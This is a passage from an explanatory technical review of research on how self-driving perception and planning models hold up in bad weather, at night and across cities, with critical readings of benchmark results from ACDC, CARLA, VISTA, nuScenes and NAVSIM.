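ACDC differs from Cityscapes in its camera and streets as well as its weather, and the team's scores for another network, DeepLabv3+, suggest that these other differences matter. On night images, it scored 25.0 after training on Cityscapes and 59.2 after training on ACDC's night images. But it scored 46.0 after training only on ACDC's rain images, which were all taken by day, so about 21 of the 34 points gained did not require training on night images. The network may have adapted to the camera and the look of Swiss streets,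 or learned to rely less on clean colours.

The average over 19 classes also exaggerates the difficulty for steering. When DeepLabv3+ was trained on the condition being tested, its score for the road was between 91.9 and 94.7 in all four conditions. Scores for other classes varied much more, so a network that finds the road may still miss a person on it. The score for people was 53.5 in fog and 78.2 in snow, and the score for traffic signs was 54.4 at night and more than 70 in the other conditions.

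### Unreadable parts of the image

A driving system could be more careful if the network's output showed which parts of the image are unreadable. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore introduced a second score, which requires the network to also output a confidence value for each pixel. The score is higher when confidence is low at pixels the mask marks as unreadable and high elsewhere.

They compared DeepLabv3+ with full confidence everywhere, with its own confidence values, and with the annotators' mask in place of those values.

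| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full everywhere | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| The network's own | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| The annotators' mask | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

The mask raised the score by 7.9 points at night and by 1.5 in rain and snow, which suggests that darkness causes a more harmful loss of information than the other conditions. Using the network's own confidence values was worse than using no confidence estimate, because the network often assigned high confidence to things that were not visible and low confidence to things it had recognised correctly.

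### Learning from unlabelled bad-weather images

Labelling took 3.3 hours per image, so the team also tested eight domain adaptation methods, which use labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images. All eight used the same older network, which scored 38.0 on ACDC without adaptation. Six methods lowered the score. The best, FDA, raised it to 45.7.

With labels for 100 ACDC images, the same network reached 47.1, and with labels for all 1,600 training images it reached 55.3. In 2021, a team with about 330 hours for labelling would have done better to label 100 images than to use any of the eight methods.

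A ninth method, MGCDA, used the matched clear-weather images for guidance and raised another network's score from 43.7 to 48.7. The same network scored 65.3 when trained with full labels.

### Steering in 15 kinds of simulated weather

ACDC tests recognition rather than driving. In *Towards Generalizing Sensorimotor Control Across Weather Conditions* (2019), Khan, Wenzel and colleagues tested steering in a version of the CARLA simulator with 15 kinds of weather. They recorded 6,500 images in one town in a single kind of sunny weather and used steering labels for only 3,200 of them.

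The method has three steps:

1. A network called the teacher learns to steer from the 3,200 labelled images.
2. Image translators, which need no steering labels, turn the sunny images into ten other kinds of weather.
3. A second network, the student, learns to steer from the translated images. The road has not moved, so the original label still applies. For images without a label, the student copies the teacher's steering on the sunny version.

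The team tested both networks on turns in CARLA's other town at a fixed throttle. They also trained an "oracle" network on steering labels for all 15 kinds of weather. The values below are the percentage of time that the car stayed in its lane.

| Test weather | Teacher | Student | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled sunny weather | 92.2 | 94.0 | 99.8 |
| Ten kinds with translated images | 51.9 | 81.3 | 97.6 |
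| Four kinds without translated images | 69.5 | 87.5 | 98.6 |
| All 15 | 59.3 | 83.8 | 98.0 |

The oracle never fell below 93.8% in any weather, so the simulated images contained enough information to steer by. The teacher therefore failed in bad weather mostly because the images looked unfamiliar. The student also improved in the four kinds of weather for which it had no translated images, so it had not simply memorised the ten kinds for which it did.

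The student's time in lane rose from 32.5% to 90.4% in hard rain at noon, but only from 34.3% to 58.4% in hard rain at sunset. The oracle reached 94.0% at sunset, so the student could have learned to do better. Part of the remaining gap is unrelated to weather, because the oracle had trained in the test town and the student had not.

The student was still far from safe. At 83.8%, the car spent about a sixth of each turn outside its lane. The tests also used the same early CARLA conditions as before, which did not include night or snow.

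Khan and colleagues also compared the student with a smaller version that used only its first few layers. The two had practically the same offline error in 12 of the 15 kinds of weather, but they drove differently in some of these. In one, the full version stayed in its lane 85% of the time and the smaller version 92%.

Some of the same researchers later tried to do without recorded steering. In *Self-Supervised Steering Angle Prediction for Vehicle Control Using Visual Odometry*, Khan, Wenzel and Cremers (2021) calculated the car's path from video by visual odometry, which estimates a camera's movement from one frame to the next. This worked on a cloudy day in CARLA but failed in hard rain, which suggests that a method that produces its own labels may stop working in the conditions where labels are scarce. To get around the failure, they trained a teacher on the cloudy images and a student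 on copies translated into rain.

### Adaptation since 2025

Newer work adapts complete planners to poor images. *RoCA* (2025) reports that SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, became significantly worse in low light and with motion blur. Its method adjusts the planner using images of the new conditions, without recorded human driving to copy. The adjusted planner did as well as or better than one retrained in the ordinary way with recorded driving, and adding the recorded driving improved it further. This again suggests that unfamiliar appearance caused a good part of the loss.

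*GraphWorld* (2026) tests a planner on nuScenes images with artificial snow, rain and fog. Its collision rate was 0.08% on clean images and 0.16% to 0.17% in the three kinds of weather, compared with 0.30% to 0.36% for SparseDrive. These low rates come from an offline test, and the increase from 0.08% to 0.17% is only about four more collisions in about 4,800 test cases. Planners can also score well on nuScenes without relying much on their cameras, so a small increase in collisions doesn't show that a planner handles foggy images well.

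In *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL*, Khurram, Moeini and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model choose once a second whether to accelerate, brake, change lanes or carry on in CARLA. Its input included its earlier decisions and a score for each, so it could improve during a drive without changing its weights. In the worst weather and densest traffic on one map, this raised its safety score from 0.37 to 1.00, the maximum.

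That is a large gain, but it probably has little to do with weather. Without the list of earlier decisions, the model's safety score in the same dense traffic was 0.07 in clear weather, lower than in the worst weather, so traffic seems to have been the main difficulty. The model also received a written description of the weather and the nearby vehicles, so it didn't have to detect them through fog.

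## Which changes break a steering model: the 2026 five-factor study

In a February 2026 preprint, Mallak and Maalouf compared the effects of weather and darkness with those of other changes, such as moving from the countryside to a city. They trained steering models in VISTA, the simulator that redraws recorded footage, and then varied the scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users, changing up to three at a time.

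### Counting the changes

Mallak and Maalouf describe each driving condition by five factors:

- scene (rural or urban)
- season (spring, summer, autumn or winter)
- weather (dry, rain or snow)
- time (day or night)
- other road users (cars or animals)

These values allow 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. Most of the models were trained on only one of them: a rural road in summer, in dry weather, by day, with other cars. The distance between a test condition and the training condition is the number of factors on which they differ.

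| Test condition | What differs from training | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, summer, dry, night, cars | time | 1 |
| Urban, summer, rain, day, cars | scene, weather | 2 |
| Rural, winter, snow, day, animals | season, weather, road users | 3 |

The count weights every factor equally. A snowy winter road counts as two changes, though most drivers would call it one, while moving from a country lane to a city counts as one.

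Of the 95 other combinations, 8 differ from the training condition in one factor, 24 in two and 34 in three. VISTA doesn't have footage for all of these. The paper's main results for this training condition cover 5 of the 8, 7 of the 24 and 3 of the 34. They include no rain in the countryside, no night driving outside summer and no snow at night.

All tests were closed-loop. For each condition, the model drove 100 episodes of up to 200 steps at 30 steps a second, so an episode lasted at most 6.7 seconds, enough to cover 93 metres at 50 km/h. An episode ended early if the car failed, for example by leaving its lane. A success rate of 100% means the car drove many short stretches of road without failing, which is much easier than completing a long route.

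### What a single change costs

The table shows the average drop in success when one factor changed.

| Change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Night to day | 67.4% |
| Autumn to spring | 84.6% |

The first two rows are averages over very different models, so their similar values don't mean that a city and darkness are equally hard for each model. One model used BLIP-2, an image encoder that other researchers had trained on large numbers of images and texts. That model lost 39 percentage points in the city and only 8 at night.

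*Drive Anywhere* (Wang, Maalouf and colleagues, 2023), an earlier VISTA study with the same training condition, reports the opposite problem for a network without such an encoder, which lost 45 points in the city and 70 at night. An engineer deciding whether to record more city streets or more night driving would therefore learn more from results for a model similar to their own, since the 31% averages could be badly wrong for it.

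The 6.9% average for rain is even less reliable. Only one result in the paper's detailed table changes only the rain. In that test, a BLIP-2 model trained in three conditions, including a dry city by day, had a success rate of 93.1%. That is 6.9 points below a perfect score, so the average may come entirely from this one strong model. The average doesn't show that rain is harmless to a model trained from scratch.

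The season figures are the least consistent. Going from summer to autumn or spring lowered performance by 10% to 15%, but going from autumn to spring lowered it by 84.6%. Mallak and Maalouf's appendix gives the number and length of the episodes, but not which models or how many recordings produced each season figure. The only autumn-trained model they describe was trained on a single recording. That model still averaged 51.5% over all its new conditions, so a near-total failure in spring is hard to attribute to the season and may have more to do with the particular drives.

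The 67.4% drop from night to day has a similar problem, because the paper describes no model that trained only at night.

### Why the drops don't add up

Moving from a rural road by day to a city at night reduced successes by an average of 28.6%, less than either change alone (about 31% each). Adding the two separate losses would give 62%. If each change independently removed its share of the successes, 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.48 would remain, a loss of 52%.

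Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lights make edges visible again in a city at night, which could explain why darkness does less harm there than in the countryside. At night, the network without a pretrained encoder in *Drive Anywhere* scored 30% on the rural road but 45% in the city.

The BLIP-2 model scored 60.6% in the city on a dry day, 84.8% at night and 80.7% in the rain. Street lights can't easily explain why it scored higher at night than by day. A likelier reason is that the night footage comes from other drives, possibly on easier streets. If so, changing the time of day in this study also changes the road.

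The swap from cars to animals is probably a cleaner comparison, since a simulator can add either to the same footage. The BLIP-2 model's results include eight pairs of conditions that differ only in this swap. The score changed by at most 6 points within each pair and was higher with animals in five of the eight.

Some combinations of changes lowered performance more than the individual changes did. Going from spring to summer and from day to night lowered it by 81.0%, or 82.6% with animals added. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that a change of season makes darkness more harmful. However, these figures must come from models trained in spring, which drove worse in new conditions generally, so comparing them with the average drop of 31% for darkness isn't entirely fair. A city with rain and animals lowered performance by 22.3%, less than the city alone did.

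### Models by number of changes

The team trained three kinds of network from scratch. A fully connected network links every pixel of a shrunken image to every unit in its first layer. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine.

The researchers also trained small vision transformers on the output of three pretrained encoders: BLIP-2 and CLIP, which had learned from images with text, and DINO, which had learned from images alone. They kept the encoders' weights fixed during this training. Two other networks received the last 16 frames instead of one: a vision transformer and a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier frames.

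The table shows success rates in percent. The models learned from the same rural summer condition.

| Model | No change | One | Two | Three | All new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 encoder | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| CLIP encoder | not given | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 86.4 |
| DINO encoder | not given | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 84.0 |
| Vision transformer | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
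| Convolutional network | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 49.2 |
| Recurrent network, 16 frames | 59.0 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 | 47.0 |

The fully connected network did worst, with an average of 36.9%.

Models with pretrained encoders stayed above about 85% under three changes, but with two changes DINO scored 81.9% and CLIP 84.8%. Mallak and Maalouf give about 85% as the minimum for both cases. The gap between these models and the rest is still very large.

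All three did better with three changes than with two, which Mallak and Maalouf take as evidence that the factors interact. The choice of test conditions is a simpler explanation. BLIP-2's three-change average covers only three conditions, including a snowy rural road with animals, where it scored 98.7%. Its two-change average includes the city by day with animals, where it scored 63.6%.

At least for this model, the number of changes is a poor guide to how well it will drive, and sorting the same results by scene is more informative. The BLIP-2 model averaged 96.3% across the nine rural conditions and 76.8% across the six urban ones. Changing only the scene, from rural to urban, lowered its score far more than making three changes within a rural scene.

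The vision transformer without pretraining gets steadily worse as changes accumulate, though more than two thirds of its total loss comes with the first change. It leads the convolutional network by 17 points, but the earlier study, *Drive Anywhere*, reports that convolutional networks and transformers trained from scratch did about equally well. The convolutional network in that study averaged 55% on 14 of the same 15 conditions. The 17-point lead may depend on the particular convolutional network or on how the team trained it.

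### Sixteen frames instead of one

In new conditions, the transformer given 16 frames averaged 8 points lower than the one given a single frame, even though 16 frames contain more information.

Mallak and Maalouf describe the multi-frame models as more resilient to the first change, since the transformer's score fell only from 61.0% to 60.5%. But it was already failing often on the kind of road it had trained on, and the single-frame version still scored slightly higher after one change, at 63.3%. The experiment shows that this way of adding frames made driving worse even in-distribution. We can't tell from it whether a multi-frame model that drives well in-distribution would cope better with darkness or snow, and Mallak and Maalouf say that combining frames needs more careful design.

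### Whether snow is new to a pretrained encoder

The study counts night or snow as new if the small network that steers the car has not trained on it. But an encoder trained on large collections of internet images has almost certainly trained on pictures of dark streets and snowy roads. Even if the steering network has never trained on snow, it receives features from an encoder that already recognises a snowy road.

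The results fit this explanation. In winter snow, the BLIP-2 model scored 99.1%, while the *Drive Anywhere* network without pretraining scored 14%. Daytime city driving remained difficult for the BLIP-2 model, perhaps because its steering network had never learned to drive on city streets, even if BLIP-2 could recognise them.

Someone who wants a car to handle snow has little reason to care whether the model learned about snow from driving footage or from holiday photographs. The source matters more for conditions that are also rare on the internet, because the 99.1% figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle them.

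In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence on appearance. They used an image generator to restyle 2,304 real scenes from NAVSIM, for example as heavy snow, sunset or motion blur, while trying to keep the road layout, and therefore the correct path, unchanged. They tested three planners, each with its original encoder and then with a frozen DINOv3, a newer version of DINO. They also trained the original planners on five of the ten styles and tested all versions on the other five. The table shows how much each planner's extended NAVSIM score fell on the restyled images.

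| Planner | Original | Also trained on other styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

With a smaller DINOv3 as its encoder, Latent TransFuser's score on the restyled images fell by 2.2% when the encoder was frozen and by 7.5% when it could change during training. Training had presumably adapted the encoder to the look of the training images. These tests score short plans rather than continuous driving, and none of the ten styles depicted night, so they support only part of Mallak and Maalouf's result.

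Pretraining helped less when objects changed than when appearance did. SimLingo builds on a pretrained vision-language model but lost more of its score on the changed Fail2Drive routes than TransFuser++ did. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that such pretraining alone does not necessarily help. They chose scenarios unlikely to appear in real driving datasets because it is hard to check what data a large pretrained model was trained on.

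Pretrained encoders also differ in how useful they are. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tested agents that navigate simulated houses whose surfaces look different from those in training. At the mildest level of change, an agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 52% for an agent whose encoder was trained from scratch. Agents with frozen I-JEPA and MAE encoders succeeded at most 47% and 35% of the time, respectively. The study didn't test driving, but its results suggest that a steering model's performance in new conditions may depend on which pretrained encoder it uses.

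### The delay

The vision transformer without pretraining took 16.8 milliseconds per decision. DINO took about 2.4 times as long, CLIP took about 4 times as long, and BLIP-2 took 2,355 milliseconds.

At 50 km/h, a car travels 23 centimetres in 16.8 milliseconds, 56 centimetres in the time DINO takes, and 33 metres in the time BLIP-2 takes. A model that reacts 33 metres late can't steer a car through a bend, however good its decision. DINO and CLIP are more realistic choices because they are far faster than BLIP-2 and their average success is only 2 to 5 points lower.

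BLIP-2 is slow here because the method reruns part of it for every patch of the image. *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026), by a related team, reduced the work by using only a random half of the patches in each frame. This raised average success on 14 new conditions from 84.2% to 90.4%, perhaps because the driving network could no longer depend on details in particular patches.

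The paper reports a speed-up of 2.43 times, but that figure comes from adding the percentage gains of the separate components. The components' times add up to about 2.19 seconds before and 1.13 seconds after, a speed-up of 1.9 times. Even 1.13 seconds is too slow for ordinary traffic. The delay also depends on the computer and the software, since *Drive Anywhere* reports about three decisions per second for a similar BLIP-2 model in a car.

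### More recordings

Mallak and Maalouf report that going from 5 to 14 recordings raised average success in new conditions by 11.8 points, but 7.0 of those points came from a change of season. The 5 recordings were from spring and the 14 were from summer. Average success was 45.4% with the 5 spring recordings, 52.4% for a vision transformer trained on 5 summer recordings, and 57.2% with the 14 summer recordings, so the extra recordings added 4.8 points.

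The extra recordings helped most when several things changed. Success rose from 36.3% to 49.4% with three changes, but fell slightly, from 65.5% to 63.3%, with one change.

The model trained on one autumn recording scored 51.5%, better than the one trained on five spring recordings. Mallak and Maalouf conclude that the content of the data can matter as much as the amount. That is plausible, but the two models were also tested on different conditions, because autumn was new to one and spring to the other. The paper also doesn't say whether each model was trained more than once, which matters because the random seed alone could change success by tens of percent in the NoCrash experiments.

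### Training in winter

The paper's most surprising advice is to train on snowy winter roads if a car is likely to face one change in conditions at a time. This advice is based on results from three vision transformers, each trained on five recordings.

| Training condition | One change | Two | Three | All new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer, dry | 65.5 | 50.0 | 36.3 | 52.4 |
| Winter, snow | 98.0 | 49.1 | 40.5 | 50.9 |
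| Spring, dry | 77.0 | 40.6 | 27.7 | 45.4 |

The 98.0% is less impressive than it looks because only one condition in the paper's list differs from the winter training condition in a single factor. It has the same snowy road with animals instead of cars, one of the mildest changes in the study. The summer model's one-change tests include a city and a rural night, while the spring model's include neither.

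The column therefore compares an easy test for one model with much harder tests for another, so it is not a good reason to collect winter data first. With two or three changes, each model was tested in several conditions, and winter and summer training gave fairly similar results.

### A second training condition

The team also trained BLIP-2 models on more than one condition. Adding rural summer nights to the rural summer days raised the success rate in the city by day from 60.6% to 70.1%, although none of the added footage was from a city. The success rate on rural summer days fell from 100% to 98.3%.

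The result is encouraging for varied data, but the size of the gain is uncertain. If each of 100 episodes counts as a pass or a fail, the 9.5-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points. Driving both models on the same routes should reduce that error. The paper also doesn't give the number of recordings in each mixture, so the model trained on more varied data may also have had more data.

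Adding a third training condition, the city on a dry summer day, raised success in a rainy city from 78.7% to 93.1%. This gain shows the value of recording the kind of place where the model will drive. However, success on snowy rural roads fell from 99.4% to 94.1%.

When a model is trained on several conditions, the paper appears to count a factor as changed only if its value occurs in none of them. By that rule, a city at night counts as zero changes from the three-condition mixture, which contains cities by day and rural roads by night. A model trained on that mixture has still never driven in a city at night and might perform worse there, but the paper's table gives no result for this case.

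### Repeat studies and road tests

No other team seems to have repeated the five-factor study. The two closest studies, *Drive Anywhere* and *See Less, Drive Better*, share authors with it and use the same simulator, VISTA, so any fault in VISTA's footage would affect all three.

One such fault appeared in *Drive Anywhere*. When the simulated car strayed far from the centre of its lane, VISTA had nothing to draw at the edge of the image and left it black. The driving model had learned to use these black areas to steer back. Much of the image is dark at night anyway, so losing this cue might explain part of the drop in performance in simulated night driving, though nobody has tested this.

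Mallak and Maalouf list their use of simulation and their coarse categories as limitations. "Night" covers both a lit avenue and an unlit lane, and "rain" covers everything from drizzle to a downpour.

The related studies did include tests in a real Lexus. *Drive Anywhere* tested its models on a rural track in summer, using different stretches of road from the training data, which had been recorded in summer two years earlier. The model without a pretrained encoder failed to stay in its lane 7.3 times per kilometre and hit 46 of 50 obstacles, such as cones and chairs. The BLIP-2 model stayed in its lane throughout and hit one obstacle.

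That is good evidence that a pretrained encoder helps on a real road, but the test used the same scene and season as the training data. Mallak and colleagues tested further from the training conditions, in a dim underground car park without clear lanes. They report that the car drove correctly and avoided cones and boxes, but do not say how many attempts or takeovers there were.

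## From Boston to Singapore: transfer between cities

When a company moves its cars to another city, the streets, buildings, signs and local driving habits all change at once, and sometimes the side of the road cars drive on changes too. The nuScenes dataset allows a simple test of such a move because it has recordings from Boston, where cars drive on the right, and Singapore, where they drive on the left. Most studies train on both cities, but a planner can also be trained on either city and tested on the other.

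### One city for training, the other for testing

*Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between Boston and Singapore with LAW, a planner that also learns to predict how its image features will change as the car moves. The training data consisted of 2.1 hours from Boston and 1.7 hours from Singapore. The test was offline and measured the L2 error of three-second plans.

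The team tested the same planner with different image encoders. LAW's usual encoder, Swin, had learned from labelled photographs. The others had learned by self-supervision, which needs no labels. I-JEPA, for example, hides parts of an image and learns to predict their features from the visible parts. Some encoders had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and others on nuScenes. While the planner trained, the team either kept an encoder's weights fixed ("frozen") or let them change ("tuned").

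These are six of the 19 versions, with errors in metres. The ratio is the error in the new city divided by the error in the training city.

| Encoder | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Ratio | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 0.60 | 5.86 | 9.77 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| I-JEPA, ImageNet, frozen | 0.60 | 5.87 | 9.78 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
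| I-JEPA, ImageNet, tuned | 0.59 | 3.61 | 6.12 | 0.73 | 5.60 | 7.67 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, square images, frozen | 0.61 | 4.05 | 6.64 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes, wide images, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 1.40 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet, tuned | 2.38 | 3.50 | 1.47 | 3.69 | 3.80 | 1.03 |

With Swin, the planner trained in Boston transferred poorly to Singapore, with its collision rate rising from 0.32% to 6.19%. The planner trained in Singapore transferred much better, with a collision rate of 0.62% in Boston compared with 0.58% in Singapore.

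The ratio exaggerates this asymmetry somewhat because it compares scores from two different tests, and the Singapore test seems to be harder. Comparing two planners in the same city is fairer and still shows a large difference. The Boston-trained planner had 6.7 times the error of the local planner in Singapore, while the Singapore-trained planner had 1.9 times the error of the local planner in Boston.

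### Why the Boston-trained planner failed

Naeinian and colleagues suggest that planners trained in right-hand traffic learn assumptions that don't hold in Singapore. That may be part of the reason, but an experiment with two cities can't show it, because Boston and Singapore also differ in other ways. The team also did not separate the effects of weather, light and season.

The size of the error suggests that the Swin planner also got the car's speed wrong in Singapore. Its average error was already 3.55 metres one second into the plan. A car at the average nuScenes speed of 16 km/h travels only 4.4 metres in that time, and a lane is about 3 to 3.5 metres wide, so even a plan that headed for the wrong side of the road would hardly get that far sideways. Most of the error therefore probably lies along the road, because the planned speed was much higher or lower than the car's actual speed.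 VAD's error was similarly large when Li and colleagues set its speed input to zero.

The asymmetry also depends on the encoder. When the team tuned the ImageNet-pretrained I-JEPA encoder instead of freezing it, Singapore to Boston became the harder direction, with an error of 5.60 metres instead of 0.78. Each city's driving side was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the change.

Variety in the training data may matter too, since the Singapore planner trained on three neighbourhoods and the Boston planner on only one. The team also trained each version only once, so the result could be due to chance.

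### An encoder trained on driving images

The paper proposes self-supervised training on driving images as a remedy. Its best example is the I-JEPA encoder trained on wide nuScenes images, which cut the Boston-to-Singapore ratio from 9.77 to 1.20. This reflects better performance in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.86 to 0.95 metres and the collision rate from 6.19% to 0.49%.

However, the same encoder did badly when the planner trained in Singapore. The error was 2.50 metres in Singapore, almost three times Swin's, and 3.50 metres in Boston. The planner trained in Boston did much better in Singapore than the one trained there. There is no obvious reason why local data should do so much harm, so the Singapore training run may have failed.

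A low Singapore-to-Boston error ratio can mean that a planner drives well in both cities or equally badly in both. The wide-image encoder's ratio was 1.40, only slightly above Swin's 1.28, but its error in Boston was more than three times Swin's. DINOv2, another self-supervised encoder, had a ratio of 1.03 even though its planner had not learned to drive in either city. Its error was 3.69 metres in Singapore and 3.80 in Boston.

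Eight of the planners trained in Singapore had errors between 3.73 and 3.83 metres in Boston. Six used versions of DINOv2 and two used encoders with no earlier training. Such similar errors suggest that all eight failed in the same way, perhaps by producing nearly the same plan whatever the images showed.

The encoder had probably also trained on images of Singapore, since the team trained it on nuScenes and doesn't say that it left out either city. The result still counts as zero-shot transfer, because the planner received no examples of driving in Singapore. The network in Wayve's 2018 experiment had also trained on unlabelled images of its test road.

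The I-JEPA encoder for square images had trained on the same dataset, but the Boston-trained planner using it still had an error of 4.05 metres in Singapore. The square version worked well only from Singapore to Boston, and the wide version only from Boston to Singapore.

The paper's main results and supplement give different errors for the wide-image encoder. When the model is trained and tested in Boston, the error is 0.79 metres in the main results and 1.38 in the supplement. When it is trained and tested in Singapore, the errors are 2.50 and 4.52 metres. The Boston-trained model's error in Singapore is 0.95 metres in both, so that number is safer to rely on. The ratio of that error to the model's Boston error is 1.20 using the main results and 0.69 using the supplement.

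### Four cities on NAVSIM

NAVSIM includes three American cities as well as Singapore, which allows a partial check on how much the driving side matters. Naeinian and colleagues trained TransFuser on each city separately and on all four together. The table shows TransFuser's scores, out of 100, with its usual encoder, ResNet34.

| Training city | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
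|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

In Singapore, all three planners trained in American cities scored slightly higher than the one trained locally. This suggests that driving on the left is not the main obstacle, since the local planner should otherwise have had a clear advantage. But the evidence is weak, because the local planner was trained on only 5.8 hours of data and the Singapore test contains only 13 recordings.

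The Singapore-trained planner scored about 10 points lower in each American city than any planner trained in another American city. This reverses the nuScenes asymmetry. Naeinian and colleagues offer two explanations, that Singapore has little data and that it drives on the left. This experiment can't separate them because Singapore is both the only left-driving city and the one with the least data.

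In Pittsburgh, a planner trained on Las Vegas data scored only 1.5 points higher than one trained on Boston data, even though Las Vegas supplied six times as much. Training on all four cities raised the score in Pittsburgh from 52.9 to 75.7 and in Singapore from 41.0 to 59.9, although nearly all of the data added for Singapore came from right-hand traffic. Data from other cities can evidently help a lot once some local data is included, but it did not raise the score in Las Vegas, which already had plenty of local data.

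Self-supervised encoders had mixed results on NAVSIM. The most consistent was a frozen MAE encoder, which had learned by reconstructing hidden parts of square nuScenes images. In the camera-only Latent TransFuser, it raised the average score in unfamiliar cities by 3 to 5 points, whichever city the model was trained in. In ordinary TransFuser, the same encoder raised the average by about 1 point after training in Las Vegas or Pittsburgh, but lowered it by 3 points after training in Boston and from 48.9 to 33.8 after training in Singapore.

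The camera-only results are nevertheless better evidence for the method than the nuScenes ratio, because nuScenes contains no images of Las Vegas or Pittsburgh. With the MAE encoder, the Boston-trained planner gained about 6 points in each of those cities and 4 in Singapore, so the benefit did not depend on earlier images of the test city. The encoder may not need to be trained on driving images either. In the three unfamiliar cities, the Boston-trained planner averaged 58.3 with a larger MAE encoder trained on ordinary photographs, 59.2 with the one trained on nuScenes, and 54.0 with ResNet34.

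### The same move with other planners

Three other studies tested transfer between the two nuScenes cities and found much smaller drops in performance. Fang and colleagues, whose method adjusts a planner as it runs, trained SparseDrive only on Boston. Before any adjustment, its error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in the three Singapore neighbourhoods. *RoCA* gives results for SparseDrive and a small version of VAD, from Boston to Singapore and from Singapore to Boston.

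In the third study, *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained UniAD only on data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. The table shows the errors of all these planners in the unfamiliar city, without adaptation.

| Planner | Study | Boston to Singapore (m) | Singapore to Boston (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAW with Swin | Naeinian and colleagues | 5.86 | 1.11 |
| VAD | *RoCA* | 1.25 | 1.16 |
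| SparseDrive | *RoCA* | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| SparseDrive | Fang and colleagues | 1.06 to 1.32 | not tested |
| UniAD | Qian and colleagues | not tested | 1.05 |

The scoring programs may differ slightly, so small differences between studies mean little. But LAW's 5.86 metres is far from every other result, and in *RoCA* neither direction of transfer is consistently harder.

LAW and SparseDrive had almost the same error in Boston, 0.60 and 0.61 metres, so their Boston scores did not predict the difference. One possible explanation is ego status, which includes the car's speed and can largely replace the cameras on nuScenes. *RoCA* lists SparseDrive as a planner that receives it. But it lists VAD and UniAD as planners that don't, and their errors were only slightly above 1 metre, so a lack of ego status alone doesn't lead to an error of almost 6 metres.

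Training time may also have mattered. Naeinian and colleagues went through the training images 12 times, while Fang and colleagues went through them 100 times in a first stage and 10 times in a second. Nobody has tested LAW with the longer training or SparseDrive with the shorter one, so the cause remains unknown. For now, the 5.86 metres seem to reflect a fault in one planner or its training more than the difference between the two cities.

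A planning error of about 1 metre may understate how hard it is to transfer to Boston. Qian and colleagues also tested a separate network that draws a top-down map from camera images. Without Boston in the training data, that network's score in Boston fell from 76.0 to 43.5, while UniAD's planning error rose only from 0.87 to 1.05 metres. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added artificial rain to VAD's images.

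Some of these losses would also occur within a single city, because the home scores come largely from streets that are also in the training data. A Boston-trained planner would probably do worse on a new Boston street too, but none of the four studies measures how much worse. To isolate the effect of changing cities, researchers would need to compare scores on familiar streets, new streets in the same city, and streets in the other city.

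### Redrawing Singapore as Boston

CityGen generates training images meant to look like the target city. It takes the lane lines and object positions from a recorded Singapore scene and generates new camera images with that layout. The style comes from a vision-language model's written descriptions of unlabelled Boston footage. UniAD trains first on these images and then on the real Singapore recordings.

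This reduced UniAD's error in Boston from 1.045 to 0.984 metres, about a third of the way to the 0.871 metres it reached after training on both cities. When the captions described Singapore instead, the error rose to 1.169 metres, which suggests that the style of the target city matters.

CityGen keeps the lanes and vehicles where they were in Singapore so that the original labels remain correct. The generated traffic must therefore still keep left, so a planner can learn from it what Boston looks like but not to drive on the right.

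### Adapting during the drive

Fang and colleagues' method changes only some of the values that rescale and shift signals between a network's layers. In SparseDrive, it changes 7,680 of about 86 million weights. The paper reports an average share of 0.11%, but its counts for six models come to about 0.01%.

For each new frame, the method works as follows:

1. It calculates how uncertain the model is about the objects it detects. If the model gives an object a probability q, the uncertainty is −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q). This is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.06 for 0.99.
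2. It runs the planner again on the previous frame and measures the squared distance between the position predicted for the present moment and the car's actual position.
3. It adds the two results and calculates a small change to the weights that should lower the sum.
4. It limits each changed weight to within 0.005 of a running average of its earlier values.
5. It keeps the change only if the planner's prediction in step 2 would have been better with it.

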